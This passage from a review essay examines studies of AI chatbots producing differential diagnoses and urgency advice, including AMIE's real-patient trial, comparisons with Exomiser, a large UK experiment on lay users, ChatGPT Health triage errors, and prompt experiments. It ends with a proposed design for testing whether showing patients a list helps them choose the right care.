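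A physician watched every chat live and could stop it if the patient seemed at risk of harm, became very distressed or asked to end it. None of the physicians had to stop a chat, but they sometimes stepped in with a comment. In one chat, AMIE had described a past operation as upcoming, and in another, the physician clarified when the patient should seek emergency care. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that the physicians corrected or added to as many as six chats.

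Eight weeks after each appointment, three internists who had not seen AMIE's output read the patient's records and decided on a final diagnosis. Two physicians then looked for that diagnosis on AMIE's list of possible diagnoses, counting exact and very close matches. AMIE ranked the final diagnosis first for 55 of the 98 patients (56%), among the first three for 73 (74%), and among the first seven for 88 (90%).

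The reference standard could favor AMIE. For 52 patients, no test confirmed the diagnosis, so it rested on a clinician's judgment, and the patient's doctor may already have read AMIE's list. If the doctor wrote "sinusitis" in the record because AMIE had suggested it, that would count as a success for AMIE. This bias probably explains only a little of the result, because AMIE's accuracy was also high for the 46 patients whose diagnosis a test had confirmed.

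Brodeur and colleagues took each doctor's differential from the patient's notes and had three internists rate it alongside AMIE's, without telling them which was which. The ratings did not differ significantly (p = 0.6), but with 98 patients, the study could have missed a modest difference in either direction. The researchers did not calculate the same accuracy figures for the doctors as for AMIE.

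Several features of the comparison make it hard to say who was really better:

- AMIE usually wrote the longer list, so the researchers cut each pair of lists to the length of the shorter one. The ratings therefore don't cover the full lists that patients read, with any useful or distracting extras.
- The doctors could examine patients and read their records, and AMIE could do neither.
- Many of the doctors had read AMIE's transcript. In 57% of the 44 visits where they reported doing so, they thought it had probably or definitely changed what they did.
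- The raters guessed which plans and lists were AMIE's in 84% of cases and guessed correctly in 59%. About 70% of their guesses were therefore right, compared with 50% by chance.

The study also compared the doctors' plans for tests, treatment and follow-up with AMIE's, which patients and doctors did not see. The raters found both sets similarly safe and appropriate, but considered the doctors' plans more practical and better value. Brodeur and colleagues suggest that AMIE was right to keep a broader differential because it had less information about each patient, but that the broader differential made its plans less efficient. A reasonable differential can therefore lead to tests that a doctor with more information would skip.

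Brodeur and colleagues also examined the running list of diagnoses that AMIE kept during each chat. AMIE's confidence rose as the chat went on, by a similar amount whether its final list was right or wrong. When the final list was right, the running list had usually been fairly accurate from the first turn and improved with more questions. When the final list was wrong, more questions did not improve the running list. The researchers compare this to premature closure in doctors. A language model graded the running lists, so these findings are less certain than those for the final lists.

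Every patient in the study used AMIE. Without a comparison group, the study can't show whether chatting with AMIE led to faster or more accurate diagnoses, or to better care. A single group is reasonable for the study's purpose, which was to find out whether such chats are practical and safe enough to study further.

The clinic's staff had also screened out anyone who needed emergency care, which would have excluded the woman who became breathless after her hip operation. None of the participants needed AMIE to send them to hospital, so the study did not test whether it would recognize an emergency. The study also excluded pregnant patients and mental health complaints. Google's parent company, Alphabet, funded the work.

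### An older program that did better

For rare genetic diseases, it is also useful to compare chatbots with the specialized software that clinics can already use. A language model could diagnose these diseases better than a general doctor but worse than that software.

Reese, Chimirri and colleagues (2026) found that large language models have not reached the diagnostic accuracy of traditional tools. They tested seven models against one such tool, Exomiser, which compares a patient's abnormalities with the known profile of each disease. The test used 5,213 published cases covering 378 genetic diseases. The researchers described each patient with an average of 16 standard medical terms and turned the same information into a prompt for the language models.

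| | Top-1 accuracy | Top-3 accuracy | Top-10 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exomiser | 35.5% | 46.3% | 58.5% |
| o1-preview, the best language model | 23.6% | 31.2% | 36.8% |
| Meditron3-70B, the best medical language model | 19% | 28% | 31% |

The language model's main problem was leaving the right disease off its list. When o1-preview listed the right disease among its first ten candidates, it ranked that disease first 64% of the time, slightly more often than Exomiser did (61%). The right disease was usually missing, so a prompt that made the model compare its candidates more carefully would not fix the problem.

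Exomiser had some advantages in this test. It was designed for standard terms like the ones in these cases, while language models usually work with ordinary descriptions. The scoring program matched each answer to an entry in a disease catalog and could not match 6% of the language models' answers, which is too few to explain the whole gap. However, the test excluded genome analysis, which Exomiser can do in ordinary use, to keep the comparison fair.

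In this comparison, o1-preview's general capability was not enough to match a program built for the task. The result is already dated, because o1-preview came out in 2024 and current models are much stronger. No clinicians took part, so the comparison doesn't show how doctors would have done on these cases.

### How much do results vary?

*Comparing Diagnostic Accuracy of Clinical Professionals and Large Language Models* (Shan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 30 studies with 4,762 cases, 19 language models and at least 193 clinicians. For the best model in each study, the first-listed diagnosis was correct in 25% to 97.8% of cases, and triage accuracy ranged from 66.5% to 98%.

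Clinicians were more accurate in 20 of the 30 studies and language models in ten. The review gives the clinicians' share as 33.7%, which must be a mistake, since 20 out of 30 is 66.7%. These counts don't measure how often clinicians are better in general, because the clinicians ranged from trainees to specialists with more than 30 years' experience, and the cases ranged from emergency visits to eye disease. The same model could be more accurate than one group of clinicians and less accurate than another.

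Shan and colleagues rated 20 of the studies as having a high risk of bias, mainly because they used cases with a known diagnosis. Fourteen used small sets of cases, and none used a model to diagnose patients during live care. Most tested GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, so the review provides little evidence about current models. Reese and colleagues found similar problems in 36 earlier studies of language models' differentials, half of which had 78 cases or fewer.

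Fewer studies compare newer models with clinicians. SymptomAI's differentials were better than those of doctors who read the same chats but could not ask their own questions. Microsoft's MAI-DxO, which also chooses which tests to order, was more accurate than generalist physicians in a simulation and chose cheaper tests, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (2026).

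Other recent studies show that newer models' results depend heavily on the information they are given. *Performance of DeepSeek V3.2 and ChatGPT 5.1 in Musculoskeletal Triage* (2026) tested the two models on outpatients with low back pain. Their differentials scored 1.27 and 1.34 on average for agreement with the correct diagnoses when the models saw only the main complaint, and 2.02 and 2.03 when they had more information. With only the complaint, the models scored lowest on infections, which is worrying because a spinal infection is a cannot-miss diagnosis.

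In *Language-Specific Differences in Large Language Model Diagnostic Reasoning* (2026), GPT-5's differentials were about equally good in English and Polish. It got the final diagnosis right in 96.7% of the English cases and 89.7% of the Polish ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

### Why a good list doesn't show that listing helps

The studies support the claim that AMIE writes differentials as good as a doctor's, but not the claims that differentials help doctors avoid mistakes or that writing them improves AMIE's advice.

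Comparing a chatbot with doctors doesn't show whether writing a differential improves the chatbot's advice. Suppose doctors give the right urgency advice to 85 of 100 patients, and a chatbot that writes a differential first gives it to 90. Without the differential, the same chatbot might get 84 right, in which case the differential explains its lead. It might also get 90, which would mean the differential made no difference, or 93, which would mean it did harm.

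None of the studies above compared the same system with and without a differential. In the tests with published cases and rare diseases, the researchers asked for the list itself, so they had no separate advice to score. In its chats with actors and patients, AMIE kept a running list while it asked questions and gave a final list for people to grade. The accuracy figures describe the final list, which might have been just as good without the running one.

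AMIE differed from the doctors in many other ways. It was trained on far more medical text than anyone could read, it wrote longer replies, and it was working in its usual medium. Any of these could have contributed to its results.

Comparing one chatbot with and without the list would rule these out. Researchers would have to score something both versions produce, such as a single final diagnosis or advice on how soon to see a doctor, because the version without a list could not be scored on top-k accuracy.

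## Does a list of possible diagnoses lead patients to safer decisions?

A good list of possible diagnoses does not reliably lead people to the right care. In a large randomized experiment, chatbots that could nearly always name a relevant condition did not help their users choose where to seek care. Chatbots have also named a dangerous condition but still advised waiting. But none of these studies gave people the same advice with and without a list, so the effect of the list itself is uncertain.

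A differential can help the hip patient's daughter only if she mentions the operation and the chatbot lists a blood clot. She then has to notice it among the other candidates, take it seriously and call an ambulance. Even an excellent list won't help if she misses any of her steps.

### Where the right diagnosis gets lost

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested this whole path with 1,298 adults in the UK. Participants imagined having one of ten illnesses, based on a written scenario that included symptoms, medical history and some irrelevant details. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home. Most of this last group, the control group, used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website, usually the National Health Service's. Participants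 could complete two scenarios, and each group provided 600 responses.

Participants chose one of five levels of care, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions behind their choice. Three doctors had agreed on the right level of care for each scenario. Four other doctors had written differentials, and a participant's answer on conditions counted as correct if it included any condition on their combined list.

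The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named a relevant condition when given the scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Mentioned a relevant condition when talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Chose the right level of care when given the scenario | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

Participants who used these models named a relevant condition in at most 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in at most 44.2%. The control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition and was also more likely to name a dangerous one. But it did not choose the right level of care significantly more often, so people who knew more about the possible causes did not clearly make better decisions.

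The models named a relevant condition about 95% of the time when they had the full scenario, but only about 69% of the time when they had to rely on what participants told them. In roughly half of the conversations where a chatbot did mention a relevant condition, the participant's final answer still included no relevant condition.

Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations to find out why. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out important information, and the participant added more later in only seven of those. One person with the gallstones scenario did not mention where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

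Two others described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, which can be signs of bleeding around the brain. Only one mentioned that the headache had started suddenly. GPT-4o advised that person to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Someone without medical training might not realize that a sudden start matters. If the chatbot had kept a list of possible diagnoses that included bleeding, it would have had a reason to ask how the headache started.

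The second loss came from how participants used the suggestions. The chatbots mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were relevant. Participants listed an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were relevant, so they did only slightly better than if they had picked from the chatbots' suggestions at random. The medical students who wrote good lists but chose badly from them had a similar problem, and the chatbot users had much less knowledge to help them choose.

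These results are limited evidence about differentials because the researchers did not tell the chatbots to write one before answering or compare a list with a single diagnosis. All three models also date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may ask better questions. In the SymptomAI trial, interviewing people before giving a list made the list more accurate, which could reduce the first loss but not necessarily the second.

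### Does a better differential bring better urgency advice?

Llama 3 was the best of the three models at naming a relevant condition and the worst at choosing the level of care. The two scores are not directly comparable, because several conditions counted as correct but only one level of care did. Three models are also too few to establish a pattern. Still, the ranking shows that a model can be good at one task and poor at the other on the same cases. *Performance of DeepSeek V3.2 and ChatGPT 5.1 in Musculoskeletal Triage*, a study of patients with low back pain, also scored both tasks and found that more information mainly improved the diagnoses.

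*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) provides clearer examples from a test of OpenAI's health service for consumers on 60 vignettes, each in 16 versions. One patient had type 1 diabetes and test results that met the criteria for diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous buildup of acid in the blood, and needed to go to an emergency department immediately. In one reply, ChatGPT Health called the results "most consistent with early or mild diabetic ketoacidosis" but advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. As with the child who had signs of appendicitis, the model identified the danger but did not give advice that reflected it.

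The study's best-known result is that ChatGPT Health under-triaged 51.6% of emergencies, recommending less urgent care than the patient needed. That figure comes from 64 responses about just two illnesses. It under-triaged a worsening asthma attack in 28 of 32 responses and ketoacidosis in five of 32. It did not under-triage any of the 128 responses about stroke, meningitis, severe allergic reactions and a tear in the aorta. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), the researchers' press release, describes the failures as cases where the danger is less obvious.

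The test format also affects the measured error rate. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave one version of each vignette to six other models. On the same two illnesses, the models under-triaged 17% of the time with the original prompt, which required them to choose one of four letters. When patients' messages were in everyday language, the models under-triaged 50% of the time if they could answer freely and 21% of the time if they had to choose a letter.

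The graders matched the advice in every free-text "miss" to "see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours". For ketoacidosis without test results, the usual reply was to check glucose and ketones at once, see someone that day, and go to an emergency department if the readings were high or the patient could not do the tests. A patient could act safely on that advice, and a physician on the team rated 20 of 23 sampled replies as safe. But Fraile Navarro and colleagues could not test ChatGPT Health itself, so their results do not explain away its mistakes.

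### Prompts that ask for alternatives

In *Increasing Large Language Model Accuracy for Care-Seeking Advice Using Prompts*, Kopka and Feufel (2026) ran the closest test of whether considering alternatives improves urgency advice. They gave ten ChatGPT models 45 symptom descriptions that real people had posted online. The models had to recommend emergency care, a non-emergency appointment or self-care, and each ran every case ten times with three prompts.

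The default prompt asked only for an answer. The other two came from research on how experts make decisions under uncertainty:

- The "recognition-primed" prompt told the model to ask whether the case matched a familiar type, recall the usual decision, and imagine whether it would work.
- The "data-frame" prompt told the model to form an interpretation, look for details that did not fit, seek alternative interpretations and compare them.

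The data-frame prompt is similar to a differential-first prompt, but it asks for interpretations of the case, not specifically for diagnoses. The table shows overall accuracy and results for four of the models.

| Model | Default | Recognition-primed | Data-frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten models | 63.3% | 67.6% | 66.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 64.4% | 72.7% | 72.4% |
| o3 (reasoning model) | 70.7% | 75.1% | 76.2% |
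| GPT-5.1 Thinking (reasoning model) | 70.7% | 74.7% | 72.4% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking (reasoning model) | 52.0% | 53.1% | 51.8% |

Both prompts helped a little on average. Some of the gain may come from writing out any reasoning before answering, which the default prompt did not ask for. That probably doesn't explain all of it, because several reasoning models, which already reason before answering, also improved. But the recognition-primed prompt did slightly better overall without asking for a comparison of alternatives, so there is no sign that the comparison caused the gain.

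Almost all of the improvement was in self-care cases, where accuracy rose from 13.4% with the default prompt to 24.6% with the data-frame prompt and 29.8% with the recognition-primed prompt. Both prompts led to more advice that the person could wait, although considering more explanations might be expected to turn up more reasons for alarm.

That could be dangerous in an emergency, but the study included only two emergency cases. With the default prompt, every model recognized both in every run. With the data-frame prompt, GPT-4.1 recommended less urgent care in four of its 20 runs. Researchers would need to test more emergencies to tell whether this is a real risk.

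Fraile Navarro and colleagues instead told models to reason as a frontline clinician, consider separately how serious a condition might be and how soon the patient needed care, and then choose one of four levels of care. The fairest comparison is with the test in which models answered the same messages with a single letter.

| Model | Letter only | Seriousness and urgency considered separately |
|---|---|---|
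| GPT-5.3 Instant | 86.7% | 90.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 85.8% | 88.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 87.5% | 83.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.0% | 81.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80.0% | 73.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81.7% | 66.7% |

Two models improved and four got worse. The new prompt was run only once per case, so the smaller differences could be due to chance, but the drop for Gemini 3.1 Pro is large. Developers can't assume that a sensible-sounding instruction will improve urgency advice in every model.

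A chatbot can advise patients on urgency without using a differential diagnosis. *Multi-agent Self-triage System with Medical Flowcharts* (2025) describes a chatbot that uses 100 flowcharts from the American Medical Association. It finds a suitable flowchart, asks the questions on it and gives the advice at the end. In simulated conversations, the right flowchart was among its first three choices 95.29% of the time, and it followed the charts correctly 99.10% of the time. These figures don't show whether real patients would get the right care. But a developer can inspect each step, which is harder with a model that moves from a list of diagnoses to a recommendation on its own.

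### Should patients see the list?

The best argument for showing patients a differential is that it lets them see that the diagnosis is uncertain. Reading "blood clot" and "pneumonia" alongside "fat embolism" can keep the daughter from thinking the chatbot knows what is wrong. A list can also alert patients to a dangerous possibility they had not considered and give them something to ask a doctor about. Patients in the Boston trial of AMIE received their lists partly for that purpose.

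Some patients use lists of possible diagnoses to investigate for themselves. *More than Decision Support* (2026), a diary study of people using chatbots while seeking healthcare, describes a participant with a fever that doctors could not explain. The participant explored possible causes with a chatbot and ruled them out "one by one", but still had no definite diagnosis after recovering. It's impossible to know whether the participant ruled out each cause correctly, though they may have found the process useful.

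The main argument against showing the list is that a reader who can't tell the candidates apart may pick the mildest or the most frightening. In Bean and colleagues' experiment, people tended to underestimate how urgent their scenario was, whether or not they used a chatbot. Chatbot users did not give significantly higher estimates than the control group, so there was no clear sign that the chatbots alarmed people unnecessarily, but they did not correct the underestimation either.

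That experiment can't show how much anxiety a list would cause, because nobody in it was ill. Reading "pulmonary embolism" is probably much more frightening for someone whose mother can't breathe than for a paid participant with an invented illness. A list could also reassure people too much, as an incomplete checklist seemed to reassure the students in Kämmer and colleagues' study.

A list of possible diagnoses could also lead to unnecessary visits, because almost any symptom has at least one dangerous explanation. But chatbots already tend to recommend too much care without being asked for a list. In Kopka and Feufel's study, 88% of the models' mistakes were recommendations for more urgent care than necessary. ChatGPT Health gave overly urgent advice in 64.8% of responses about conditions that people could safely monitor at home. The figure was 95.3% when the vignettes for those conditions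 described only symptoms and history, without test results or examination findings.

It is harder to say whether this leads to more visits. Breda and colleagues cite research in which a rise in symptom searches predicted fewer outpatient visits for the same complaints. That research concerned search engines, and some people who stayed home may have needed care. They also cite evidence that older symptom checkers, which used fixed questions instead of a language model, detected emergencies more reliably than laypeople but were not consistently more accurate overall.

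Hiding the list spares patients from having to choose between diagnoses, but it also hides the uncertainty about the diagnosis. A short explanation of the main possibilities may be a reasonable compromise, provided that patients can tell what to do without choosing between them.

### A reply that is easier to act on

Hua, Na and Ayubcha (2026), in *CARE-Bench*, give an example of a reply that contains useful information but makes the next step hard to find. Someone wrote, "I feel dizzy. What should I do?" ChatGPT-5.5's reply began with advice to sit down and drink water, followed by a long list of symptoms that would justify an emergency call and then common causes, including dehydration, anemia and anxiety. The questions that would show how urgent the problem was came only at the end. Hua and colleagues argue that the right next step was to ask those questions, with brief safety precautions,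 and that a dizzy person could easily miss them.

One study tested 11 models on 269 messages from 123 cases. For each message, the right action was to ask for more information, recommend self-care, recommend a non-urgent appointment or recommend urgent care. An automated grader judged which action each reply conveyed. Without special instructions, the models' average F1 scores across the four actions (macro-F1) ranged from 31.2 to 50.4 out of 100. Telling the models to be brief, safe and action-oriented improved the scores of ten of them, and the scores then ranged from 46.9 to 63.4. Even then, the models asked for more information only 33.5% of the time when that was the right action.

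For the hip patient's daughter, a better reply might be:

> Call an ambulance now. Sudden breathlessness soon after a hip operation can be life-threatening. The cause could be a blood clot in her lungs, fat in her bloodstream or pneumonia. Tell the crew about the operation and any confusion or new spots on her chest. Spots would make fat in the bloodstream more likely.

This invented reply gives the urgency advice first and lists only three possible diagnoses. It also mentions a finding that would help distinguish them, but presents it as something to tell the ambulance crew, so that the daughter doesn't delay the call to check for it.

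The same order would not work for the dizzy person, whose message gives too little information to choose a level of care. A reply could tell them to sit down, mention a few symptoms that require an emergency call, and ask whether the room is spinning or they feel faint. It could list the possible causes after they answer.

Researchers have tested some of these features in models, but the studies below did not test how patients respond to them.

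| Feature | Closest test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Short reply focused on the next step | Hua and colleagues | Ten of 11 models gave better advice |
| Question when information is missing | Hua and colleagues | Models often skipped it, even with the improved prompt |
| Comparison of alternative explanations | Kopka and Feufel | Small average gain, mostly in self-care advice |
| Urgency considered separately from seriousness | Fraile Navarro and colleagues | Two models improved and four got worse |
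| Short list, order of candidates, probabilities or distinguishing findings | No direct comparison in these studies | Unknown |

To test the last row, researchers could give people the same advice about how urgently to seek care, with either no list of diagnoses, a list of three or a list of ten. They could also vary whether the most dangerous diagnosis comes first and whether each diagnosis comes with a probability or a finding that distinguishes it from the others. The main outcome would be whether people choose the right level of care, with anxiety measured separately.

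Language models would be a poor substitute for human participants in testing whether people use such a list well. Bean and colleagues repeated their experiment with GPT-4o simulating the participants. The simulated participants named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right level of care 57.3% of the time, much better than the real ones. How often they named a relevant condition in a given scenario was also unrelated to how often people did.
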